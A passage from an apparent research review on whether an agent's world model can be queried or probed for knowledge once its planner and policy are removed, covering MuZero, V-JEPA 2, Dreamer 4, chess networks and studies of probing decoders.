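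*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence in simulated robots controlled by TD-MPC2, an agent that plans much as V-JEPA 2 does, by sampling and refining sequences of actions. TD-MPC2's policy learns from the experience the planner collects, but it is trained to choose actions that the value function rates highly, not to imitate the planner. On the easier task of making a two-legged walker run, the policy alone did about as well as the planner. It struggled to control a humanoid or a dog, which have many more joints, while the planner performed well. Wang and colleagues then trained a policy to match the planner's choices, and it learned better.

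Engineers can get some idea of what an agent will lose without its planner from how the agent was trained. If its policy was trained to match the planner's choices, it probably keeps much of the planner's skill. By contrast, an agent like TD-MPC2 may lose most of its ability on hard tasks, which would suit people who want its knowledge but not its actions.

### Go and chess without search

Without search, AlphaGo Zero was far weaker than the full program but still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to defeat the European champion in 2015. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone, playing its most probable move, at 3,055 on the Elo scale, 89 points below AlphaGo Fan. They rated the full program at 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, so the network alone would practically never beat the full program.

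*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared the same chess networks with and without search. AlphaZero's tournament rating fell from 2,470 to 1,777 when it played from its policy alone, and Leela Chess Zero's fell from 2,858 to 2,292. The paper also tested a "value only" mode, in which the program tries each legal move and picks the one leading to the position the network evaluates as best. This mode recovered 215 of the lost points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Researchers usually count it as play without search, but it plans one step ahead because it compares the predicted outcomes of different moves, so only the policy figures describe an agent with its planner off.

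Newer networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network for Leela on games in which an earlier version had searched 600 positions per move. Using its policy alone, the network reached a rating of 2,374 and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. In initial experiments, networks trained on games by quite different models ended up almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues took this to suggest that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the network inside it.

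*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network, without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call the network master level. They point out that ratings depend heavily on the opponents. One of the networks that Ruoss's team trained was rated 2,895 against people in online blitz and 2,299 against other programs. Nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where human opponents have time to think.

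The losses are concentrated in positions that need long calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the policy on forced checkmates of different lengths:

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, so longer puzzles leave more chances for error, but this explains only part of the decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, and the network solves 77.2% of mate-in-four puzzles. If the resulting positions are about as hard as those puzzles, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for a mate in two. The network probably still does some planning internally, since researchers have found look-ahead in other Leela networks. Without that planning, it would probably score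 lower on long mates.

A policy can contain the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. In 71% of the network's failures, the correct move was its second choice. After Miłosz and colleagues trained the network for another 2,000 steps on games against itself, without search, it solved 81% of the mates in four. The extra training recovered only solutions to which the original network had given a probability of at least about 5%. Anyone reading knowledge out of a policy should therefore look at all its probabilities and not only at its top move, although the probabilities don't show that the second choice is the better one.

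### Goals without planning

All these scores measure success at a task. MuZero keeps 90.3% of its score, so it keeps most of its ability to get reward, but we can't tell from this how many questions about the game it could answer. None of these experiments tested whether an agent with its planner off could predict what would happen after a given move.

An agent can still act on its goals with planning switched off. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier examples has learned to match its planner's choices. At noon it takes the ramp without comparing any times, because the planner kept choosing the ramp at noon during training. The policy now combines the preference for short trips with the fact that the lift is busy. As in LeCun's design, engineers would have to remove the policy as well as the planner to remove that preference.

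Without its planner, the robot would also be slower to adapt to a new reward. If the engineers began penalizing the ramp, a planner using the new reward would switch to the lift at once. The policy, trained on the old reward, would keep taking the ramp until they retrained it.

A high score with the planner off is good evidence that the agent still acts towards its goal, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. TD-MPC2's policy controls the simulated dog badly, even though its training rewarded only success at running. The policy may have the same goal as the planner but be worse at reaching it.

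## What can a world model answer when it is queried directly?

Engineers can still run an agent's world model after removing its planner and policy. They supply a situation and a series of actions, and the model predicts what follows. The questions it can answer depend mostly on what its designers trained it to predict.

### Running the model forward

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a convenient example because it learned without any reward. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict an encoding of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on just under 62 hours of robot arm video. The predictor learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the frames so far and the arm's next action. Each action is seven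 numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

Leaving out some details, a query goes like this:

1. The encoder E turns the present camera picture x₀ into an encoding, z₀ = E(x₀).
2. The person asking writes down some actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, such as three short moves to the left with the gripper closed.
3. The predictor P computes the next encoding, z₁ = P(z₀, a₀). It then takes its own output as the new starting point, z₂ = P(z₁, a₁), and continues until the actions run out.
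4. A decoder turns the predicted encodings into something a person can read.

*ActField* (2026) describes the same loop for a similar model and calls it the basis for both prediction and planning. With the planner off, the person querying the model picks the actions, and the model only predicts.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pictures, so for the fourth step Assran's team trained a decoder to reconstruct real video frames from their encodings, then applied it to predicted encodings. In one test, they gave the model the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. This single example shows that prediction alone can answer a "what if" question without a planner. V-JEPA 2 had no reward-trained parts to remove, so the example doesn't show how much of this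 ability would remain after removing such parts from an agent that had them.

The decoded backgrounds were blurry, which the team blamed partly on the decoder's small capacity. A viewer can't easily tell whether a missing detail was absent from the world model or lost in decoding.

### How errors build up

After the first step, each prediction starts from an earlier prediction, so errors carry forward. Suppose each prediction of the delivery robot's position adds 1 cm of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%. After n steps, the error in centimetres is 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹. That is about 16 cm after 10 steps and 164 cm after 30, which may be enough to put the predicted position on the wrong side of a wall.

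Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2 one starting frame and the actions from a real recording, and by the last frame the model had placed a cup slightly too low. Their work covers predictions up to roughly 16 seconds ahead. Even single steps can be off, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is, and the robot's base is often out of view. When the researchers had the model estimate small arm movements from pairs of frames, its estimates were off by about 1.6 cm on movements of about 5 cm. Most of this error was a rotation that depended on the camera's position. People could correct for it by first querying the model on movements whose results they already know.

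Designers can also train a model to handle its own errors. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on two-step predictions, in which its first output became its second input. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes two more methods, used in Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its world model generates each frame by removing noise in a few passes. Hafner and colleagues found that small errors accumulated less if the network predicted the clean encoding directly rather than the change needed to reach it. They also add a little noise to past frames, so that the model tolerates imperfections in what it has generated. They report high-quality sequences of any length, but a sequence can stay sharp and plausible while drifting away from what would really have happened, so picture quality is weak evidence that a long prediction is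 right.

Dreamer 4's predictions start from random noise, so the same query can produce different outcomes. This is useful for questions about probability. If a similar model had learned the office building, an engineer could simulate the noon walk to the lift 1,000 times and count how often the lift was busy.

### How training limits the questions

A model trained to predict pictures can answer questions about what will come into view. Its answers may be unreliable for things that never affect a picture, such as the contents of a sealed parcel.

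Models like V-JEPA 2, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), predict encodings instead, and this leaves the choice of content to training. *Predictive Closure* (2026) gives their usual objective as

E‖g(f(Xₜ)) − f(Xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(f(Xₜ)),

where f is the encoder, g is the predictor and Xₜ is the observation at time t. The first term penalises errors in predicting the next encoding. The second constrains how the encodings are distributed, which stops the encoder from making the task trivial by giving every picture the same encoding. Neither term specifies that the encoding must contain a traffic light's colour or a cyclist's speed. The encoder can reduce the first term by dropping whatever is hard to predict. Assran and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model needn't waste effort on the position of every blade of grass. It is less welcome to someone whose question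 is about a detail that the encoder dropped.

Training an encoder to reconstruct the picture keeps more detail but can make prediction harder. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), researchers trained an encoder both to reconstruct observations and to capture how they change over time. With encodings of 100 numbers, it reconstructed observations nearly as well as one trained only to reconstruct them, and a world model's error in predicting the next encoding was almost 50 times lower. Designers may therefore be able to make encodings both informative and predictable.

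A world model can reconstruct images sharply and still be a poor source of information about movement. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to work out which action a robot had taken between two frames. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.40, while two encoders built to reconstruct images scored −0.55 and −0.36, even though encoders of this kind produced some of the sharpest reconstructions in the study. The models also differed in training data and design, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

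### Value equivalence and the two corridors

A value-equivalent model supports far fewer questions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define the idea in terms of policies. For a policy π, let v_π(s) be the true value of situation s to an agent that follows π, and let ṽ_π(s) be its value according to the model. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

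ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every π in Π and every s.

Grimm and colleagues call this "proper" value equivalence, to distinguish it from an earlier version that compares one step of the value calculation at a time. The condition doesn't directly require the model to predict the next situation, but they prove that a model meeting it for all policies is good enough to find the best policy, even if it leaves out many aspects of the environment.

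Suppose a maze begins at a junction where a left turn leads into a red corridor and a right turn into a blue one. The first square of each corridor is three steps from the goal, which is worth 100 points. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, an agent that always walks forward can expect 0.9² × 100 = 81 points from either square. A model could therefore place the agent in the red corridor after a right turn, and all its values for that agent would still be correct. An engineer who asked where a right turn leads would get the wrong answer, even though the model would still give the correct distance to the goal.

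The mistake would matter if the values also had to be right for a policy that walks through the red corridor but stops in the blue one. The more policies a model has to evaluate correctly, the fewer ways it can misdescribe the environment. But Grimm and colleagues prove that if a feature, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy in the set, the model can have it change in any way at all, however many policies the set contains.

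People can still ask such a model how much reward a series of actions will bring. The answer may also tell them about the things that affect reward. For example, the delivery robot loses one point per minute, so its predicted reward partly reflects how long the trip takes. But if two routes take equally long, the predicted reward may not distinguish them.

| What the model learned to predict | Example | What people can ask | What the answer may leave out |
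|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, by way of encodings that a decoder can turn back into pictures | Dreamer 4 | What will come into view after these actions? | Things that never affect a picture |
| Encodings only | V-JEPA 2 | The same, if someone trains a decoder | Details that the encoder dropped |
| Rewards, values and the agent's own moves | MuZero | How much reward will these actions bring? | Where the actions lead |

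MuZero's hidden states may contain more information than its training required. People might recover some of it with decoders, but the model's own outputs don't provide it.

### Asking about moves the agent would not make

MuZero's model should at least be able to predict reward when queried. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes the model towards value equivalence. He and colleagues, whose comparison of MuZero with and without search came up earlier, also tested how close the same agents (30 each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 20 for Breakout) came to value equivalence. They started from situations in the agents' own play, ran the learned model along a series of actions, and compared the total reward it predicted with the reward those actions earned in the real game.

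For the agent's own policy, predictions a few steps ahead had almost no error. The error then grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested, which were the same length as those used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

The researchers then tried every possible series of eight moves in Cart Pole and of four moves in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a series, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, including some that played much better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn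 noticeably different rewards.

Their last experiment, which replaced the value function with random playouts, also tested a search without the learned policy's guidance. This search started by treating all moves as equally likely. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. The policy had saved search time and also kept the search close to moves that the model could evaluate accurately.

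"What if" questions are often about actions the agent would not take, which is where MuZero's model is least reliable. The model's output does not indicate which predictions are poor. The policy provides a rough guide, because it shows how likely the agent would have been to take the actions in a query. Engineers who delete the policy to remove the agent's goals lose this guide. They could instead keep the policy disconnected from any controls and use it only for this check.

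He and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to other kinds of model, and suspect that models trained to reconstruct observations may generalise better when data is scarce. Such models still depend on their training data. When Assran's team used V-JEPA 2 to control real robot arms, they limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the data. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, which should help with questions about mistakes.

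### World models inside current agents

Dreamer agents learn from reward, but most of what their world models learn comes from predicting observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an experiment on Dreamer 3 that blocked one kind of training signal at a time from shaping the model's internal states. It concludes that the agent relies mostly on reconstructing its observations and much less on predicting rewards and values.

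Dreamer 4 separates knowledge from goals more strictly. Hafner and colleagues first train its world model on recorded video, only a small part of which needs to include the player's actions. They then add inputs that specify the agent's task and train the network to predict actions and rewards as well as video. Finally, they train the policy by RL inside the world model, updating only the policy and value function.

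In Dreamer 4, the task inputs can draw on the network's information about the game, but the part that predicts the game can't draw on the task inputs. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way so that only actions, not the current task, would directly influence the predictions. This also helps someone querying the model, because the predicted result of hitting a tree doesn't depend on whether the agent's task is to collect wood or find diamonds. The separation isn't complete, since the second stage trained the shared network partly on rewards. Even so, a person can already play inside the world model in real time with a mouse and keyboard, on a single graphics processor. This amounts to a long series of direct queries, with no planner or policy involved.

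To let people ask questions in words, Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and trained the combination on 88.5 million pairs of text with images or video. The combined model answered 84.0% of questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a benchmark about short videos. The same encoder had been used for planning with the robot arm. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses a frozen copy of V-JEPA 2's successor, V-JEPA 2.1, to help choose a robot's actions, and *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses one to answer questions.

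Kim and colleagues found that the encoder's output can contain an answer that the language model fails to give. They stacked two copies of a clip one above the other and asked whether one ran faster, slower or at the same speed. A simple decoder read the right answer from the encoder's output 86.7% of the time. The language model, after training on ordinary captions and questions, scored 33.7%, no better than guessing among the three options. A decoder placed on the connection between the encoder and the language model still scored 83.5%, so most of the information was reaching the language model. The training questions had seldom required the model to use information about speed.

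Adding training questions about altered clips raised accuracy on the speed questions to 92.8%. In these added questions, which made up about 6% of the training examples, only the change over time determines the answer, as when the same clip is played forwards and backwards. The same addition barely helped a model built on SigLIP, an encoder that learned from captions and processes each frame separately, at least at the same early point in training. So a wrong answer in words doesn't show that the world model lacks the information, and extra training can help only if the information is there.

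These systems describe videos they are shown. Their language models read from the encoder and bypass the predictor that takes the robot's actions, so users cannot query that predictor about what would happen if the arm let go of a cup. V-JEPA 2 came closer in a test on kitchen videos. The predictor from its first stage of training predicted one second ahead, and a decoder named the cook's next action from a list of 3,568 labels. The right action was among the top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. Accuracy fell as the model predicted further ahead.

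### A separate module for each kind of question

Designers could build an agent to answer questions from the start instead of adapting a finished model. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) proposes a network with a shared encoder and a separate module for each kind of query. One module marks every square the agent could reach within a given number of steps. Another gives a route and its length, a third compares two goals, and a fourth is an ordinary policy. The network receives the question along with the situation, so it can pick out the relevant information early.

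Zakershahrak tested this in small grid worlds with obstacles, from 8×8 to 32×32 squares, and compared three ways of training the network:

| Training | Overlap with the truly reachable squares | Average error in path length | Comparisons answered correctly | Reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.82 |

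An overlap of 1 means that the module marked exactly the right squares. The network trained only on questions answered them almost perfectly but acted badly in its world. Training on both questions and acting preserved most of each ability. Replacing the separate modules lowered the overlap by 0.18 and raised the path error by 5.1, more than any other change to the design. The network answered combined questions that it had never trained on, such as routes through a given waypoint, with 73% accuracy, compared with 41% for a network without separate modules. When it could decline the fifth of questions on which its confidence was lowest, it answered 95% of the rest correctly.

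These results support the hope that a system can have accurate knowledge without being good at pursuing goals. They are weaker evidence about getting knowledge out of an existing agent, because the training procedure calculated the correct answers from the environment's own rules and trained the modules on them. A designer who can do that already has the answers, so the method would be most useful if modules trained on questions with known answers also worked on questions without them. The combined queries are only a small step in that direction. Some of the modules also contain the results of planning, because finding a shortest route normally means comparing routes, and the training procedure did this in advance.

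### Does an agent know more than its reward requires?

An agent trained only on reward may be able to answer few questions about its world, because training favours knowledge that helps it earn reward and does not encourage it to keep anything else. Suppose the office building had a chute beside the loading dock that delivered any parcel instantly. A perfectly trained delivery robot would always use the chute and would need to know nothing about lifts, ramps or the kitchen door. An engineer who questioned it about the building might learn only where the chute is. The results on value equivalence make this argument more precise by showing that an agent can plan perfectly with a model that gets much of the world wrong.

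The argument is right about what reward guarantees, but real agents may know more than they need. Developers usually stop training long before an agent's behaviour is perfect, and a large network has room to keep knowledge it no longer uses. Varied tasks also demand more knowledge. A robot that has to deliver parcels, find lost visitors and report broken lights needs to know about more than the chute. This fits Grimm and colleagues' result that a model can be wrong in fewer ways when it has to evaluate more policies. In Zakershahrak's grid worlds, the network trained only to act fell between the extremes, with an overlap of 0.72 on reachable squares.

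The argument is weaker for agents that also learn by prediction, the kind Byrnes had in mind. Their knowledge doesn't depend on reward, so the worry is only that later reward training might erase some of it. Dreamer 4 avoids this by freezing its world model during RL. The risk is greater when developers train a small, fast network to copy a large agent's actions, because the copy needs only the actions and not the knowledge behind them. Developers who might want to question such an agent later should keep the large model it came from.

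## Can facts be decoded from an agent's internal state?

A world model outputs only the kinds of information its designers trained it to produce, but its internal state may hold more. Researchers try to read the rest with decoders, like those that recovered the Sokoban agent's plans. They train a decoder on examples with known answers and can then try it in situations where they don't know the answer.

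### Questions about a room

The experiment closest to Barnes's proposal came two years before it. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put RL agents in a simulated L-shaped room and tried to decode answers to English questions from their internal states. Each episode lasted 900 steps and had a new random set of objects, drawn from 50 kinds in 10 colours. The agent saw only a small first-person image. It earned a point for each object it visited and could earn the points again once it had visited them all, so a good agent kept touring the whole room.

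All the agents had the same core, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. One agent learned from reward alone, while two others also learned to predict future views. A second network started from the agent's internal state, received only the agent's next actions, and simulated up to 16 steps ahead. In contrastive prediction, this network had to pick out the actual view from decoys taken from other episodes, and in generative prediction it had to generate the view's pixels.

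The decoder was another recurrent network. It started from the agent's internal state, took in the question, ran for 12 steps and gave a one-word answer. The team trained it on the correct answers from the simulator, with a stop-gradient between decoder and agent. Like the masks in gradient routing, a stop-gradient blocks some of the adjustments that training would make. Here the decoder's errors changed the decoder's weights but not the agent's. If h is the agent's internal state and φ stands for the decoder's weights, training changes φ to reduce

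−log p_φ(answer | question, h)

and treats h as fixed. The decoder therefore had to work with whatever the agent had stored for its own purposes. The opposite choice has a use too. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) let a decoder's errors flow into a world model, and true features of the simulated world became easier to decode. That may be a good way to build an agent, but it would spoil a test of what an agent learns unprompted.

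Das and colleagues added two comparisons. An agent that received blank images showed how far guessing the commonest answers would go. Another agent trained without the stop-gradient, so it learned to answer the questions as well as to explore. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Question | Blank images | RL alone | Contrastive prediction | Generative prediction | Trained to answer |
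|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many of these as of those? (two versions) | 49 and 70 | 53 and 70 | 50 and 70 | 56 and 73 | 51 and 76 |
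| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Overall | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

Every agent except the one given blank images explored well and saw everything it needed to answer the questions. The agent trained on reward alone still did no better than the blank-image agent on shapes, colours and spatial relations. With generative prediction, most of these facts could be decoded. The generative agent and the agent in the last column scored similarly overall, at 60% and 63%, but were 24 points apart on shapes. The last column is an imperfect upper bound, since that agent did worse than the generative one on "Is there a cushion?", perhaps because its many training goals interfered with each other.

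The contrastive agent's result is puzzling because that agent had also learned to predict. Its internal state did contain more about the room than the plain agent's, since a different decoder could draw a better overhead map from it. Yet none of the versions that Das and colleagues tried, including one with decoys from the same episode, answered questions better than chance. Perhaps a few details are enough to recognise the right view, whereas producing it requires the shape and colour of everything in it. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

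A weak decoder could also make an agent appear to lack knowledge, so the team varied the number of steps the decoder ran. With the generative agent, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell. Accuracy with the plain agent stayed at chance throughout.

Another test left certain combinations out of the decoder's training, so it might learn from questions about blue cars and green tables but never about a blue table. The decoder did somewhat worse on the missing combinations than on familiar ones, but far better than chance. This matters because a decoder that works only on answers it has already seen can't be used to learn anything new from an agent. The agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment, with no change of settings.

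### What the room experiment leaves open

The facts in this experiment were about one room during one episode. Because the objects changed every time, a fact like "the chair is green" must have been in the recurrent network's short-term memory (two layers of 256 units each), not in the agent's weights. The weights held more general knowledge, such as how to recognise a chair and how a view changes when the agent turns. Barnes's proposal is mostly about this lasting knowledge, which a decoder of internal states can reach only indirectly. For example, to find out whether the lift is busy at noon, an engineer would have to show the delivery robot the corridor at noon and decode what it expects.

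The agents also had no separate planner, and they were choosing their own moves while the researchers recorded their internal states. Those states depend on the images, past actions and past rewards the agent receives, and a small extra network turns them into moves. If someone deleted that small network and replayed a recording of the same episode, the internal states would be exactly the same, so the decoder would give the same answers. But this would remove only the last step, from state to action. A recurrent network that had learned to weigh up routes internally, as the Sokoban agent did, would still do so.

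Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) had already done something similar to Atari-playing agents in *Loss is its own Reward*. They "decapitated" a trained agent by destroying the weights that produce its policy and value outputs, and kept the rest. When they retrained the agent, it recovered its skill far faster than it had first acquired it, so much of what it had learned was in the weights they kept.

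Shelhamer and colleagues could decode only limited information from intact agents trained by reward alone. They froze each network and attached decoders to the layer that feeds the policy and value outputs. One decoder had to find the swapped frame in a short sequence, and another had to infer which action lay between two frames. Most decoders fell more than 30% short of the accuracy of a network trained for the same job. The swapped-frame decoder reached only a third of that accuracy in Qbert, but 91% in Pong. The researchers concluded that features learned from reward may be narrowly tuned to the task, which fits the plain agent's failure in the room.

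### When the decoder works out the answer itself

A high score can reflect the decoder's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied decoders that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each decoder a second job, the control task, in which every word has a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. The labels mean nothing, so the decoder has to memorise them. Selectivity is then

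accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is 26 points for the linear decoder but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

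Control tasks can make a decoder look less selective than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests pointed the opposite way. Each word always gets the same random label, so the labels are easier to learn when the model's internal state makes the word easy to identify. A high score on random labels may therefore reflect the internal state rather than the decoder.

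The size of the decoder matters for world models too. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested FloWM, a model that keeps a map of a room with sliding blocks. The model received pictures for 70 steps, then 70 more actions without pictures, and a decoder had to give each block's exact square. For blocks outside the camera's view, a decoder with 7 million parameters that saw the whole map was right 89% of the time, while one with 1,282 parameters that saw a single square at a time was right 66% of the time. FloWM's memory was identical in both cases, so the larger decoder was computing part of the answer itself. It could use neighbouring squares and more complicated combinations of numbers, but the comparison doesn't show how much each of these helped.

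Even a linear decoder can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated inputs from two hidden coordinates and passed them through networks with random, untrained weights. Once a network was about 100 units wide, a linear decoder recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. The input already contained the information about the coordinates, and a wide enough network mixes it into so many combinations that some weighted sum recovers them. The paper's stricter test works in reverse, measuring how much of the network's activity the two coordinates explain. At a width of 1,024, they explained 99% of the activity in a suitably trained network and about 20% in an untrained one.

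An easier safeguard is to run the same decoder on an untrained copy of the model and on the raw input. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran both checks on IRIS, a world model for Atari games. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, a linear decoder scored 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. It scored below −1 on both an untrained model and the raw pixels, so IRIS had learned to represent the ball's position in a form the decoder could read. The paddle's position scored 0.999 with both IRIS and the raw pixels, so that score is not evidence that IRIS learned anything about the paddle.

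A decoder that works out part of the answer itself isn't necessarily a problem for someone who only wants a true answer. It becomes a problem on questions whose answers nobody can check, when the decoder's guesses look just like the agent's knowledge or when the decoder has learned to give the answers people expect.

### Information that the agent doesn't use

A decoder can also find real information that does not affect what the agent does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot-control models in simulated scenes containing several objects. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, the models went for the newly requested one in only 0.5% to 13% of trials. They nearly always went for the object named in the scene's original instruction. Yet linear decoders could accurately read the new target from the models' internal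 states.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. They trained a linear decoder for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's internal state, and trained another decoder on what remained. They repeated this until decoders did no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

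A decoder could tell from BERT's internal state whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Much of that drop came from the amount removed, since erasing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, but the remaining 44 points are evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. When the team restored the erased labels and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to 92.7%. Across six properties, decoding accuracy had no clear relation to how much BERT depended on the property.

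These figures come from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random erasure, so BERT may have made slight use of the information after all. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original procedure with similar overall results and proposed more precise erasure methods.

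Researchers can also edit information instead of erasing it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans. Another well-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how decoders could read the state of the board from the trained network but not from an untrained one. When researchers edited the network's representation of the board, its predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the edited board.

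An edit to the internal state needs a control as well, because any large enough edit will change what a network does. Zhang's study of IRIS also edited the internal state along the decoder's directions and found that larger edits changed the predictions more. It didn't report the effect of edits in random directions, so this is only weak evidence that IRIS uses the decoder's directions.

Unused information may still be useful to someone who wants to learn about the world. The robots' internal states correctly represented the instruction even though the robots ignored it. But an agent's performance doesn't show whether unused information is correct, because the agent can perform just as well when that information is wrong.

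### What decoders find in newer agents

In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), an RL agent reads a binary number one digit at a time. It chooses about half the digits, the rest are random, and it gets a reward if the final number is divisible by five. To play well, it has to track the remainder when the number so far is divided by five, which it never sees. Allchin measured how much better a linear decoder predicted this remainder from the agent's internal state than a baseline that always guessed the most common remainder.

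The setup also included an extra symbol at each step. When that symbol was pure noise, the decoder beat guessing by 14 points, and training the agent to predict the symbol couldn't help. When the symbol revealed the remainder one time in ten, the decoder beat guessing by 38 points without prediction training and 47 with it. So prediction training made hidden facts easier to decode, as in the room experiment, but only when the symbol depended on those facts.

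Allchin then generated 153 new tasks with hidden states. In 106 of them, the decoder achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing, although the same type of network could learn the state when trained on it directly. Only 2 of the agents in those 106 tasks earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. In tasks like these, which are hard to play well without knowing the hidden state, an agent that scores well probably encodes that state.

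Being able to decode a fact from an agent's internal state doesn't mean the agent uses it well. In a task that rewards sequences ending in 1000, the decoder beat guessing by 62 points, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. In a similar task that rewards sequences ending in 101, pushing the internal state towards a different hidden state produced the expected change of action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random pushes. Two of the five agents were no more sensitive to this edit than to a random push, even though Allchin could decode the hidden state.

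The number of decodable facts can depend on how many separate things the model is trained to predict. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a Dreamer-style world model on images that contained four relevant quantities and a much more conspicuous distraction. A decoder for the four quantities scored 0.10 out of a maximum of 1 when the model was trained to predict a single value, and 0.77 when it was trained to predict all four quantities. Training on one, two, three or four independent combinations of the quantities made exactly that many decodable, even when the training signal came through the value function. The model trained on a single value resembles the value-equivalent models described earlier.

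This also qualifies the success of generative prediction in the room. Objects there filled much of the picture, so a network had to keep track of them to draw it. In Vakalis's images, the distraction dominated what the model learned to reconstruct, and the four quantities needed their own training targets, although reconstruction was enough when each frame showed the quantities plainly.

How accurately facts can be decoded from a world model is a weak guide to how well the model supports planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Decoders for the state of the scene scored 0.89 or 0.90 on all four, while the share of successful plans ranged from 49% to 93%. Likewise, *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that matched or beat a rival on every decoding test in a simple two-room environment but planned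 worse there. This is encouraging for Barnes's purpose because facts can be just as readable in a model that is poor for planning.

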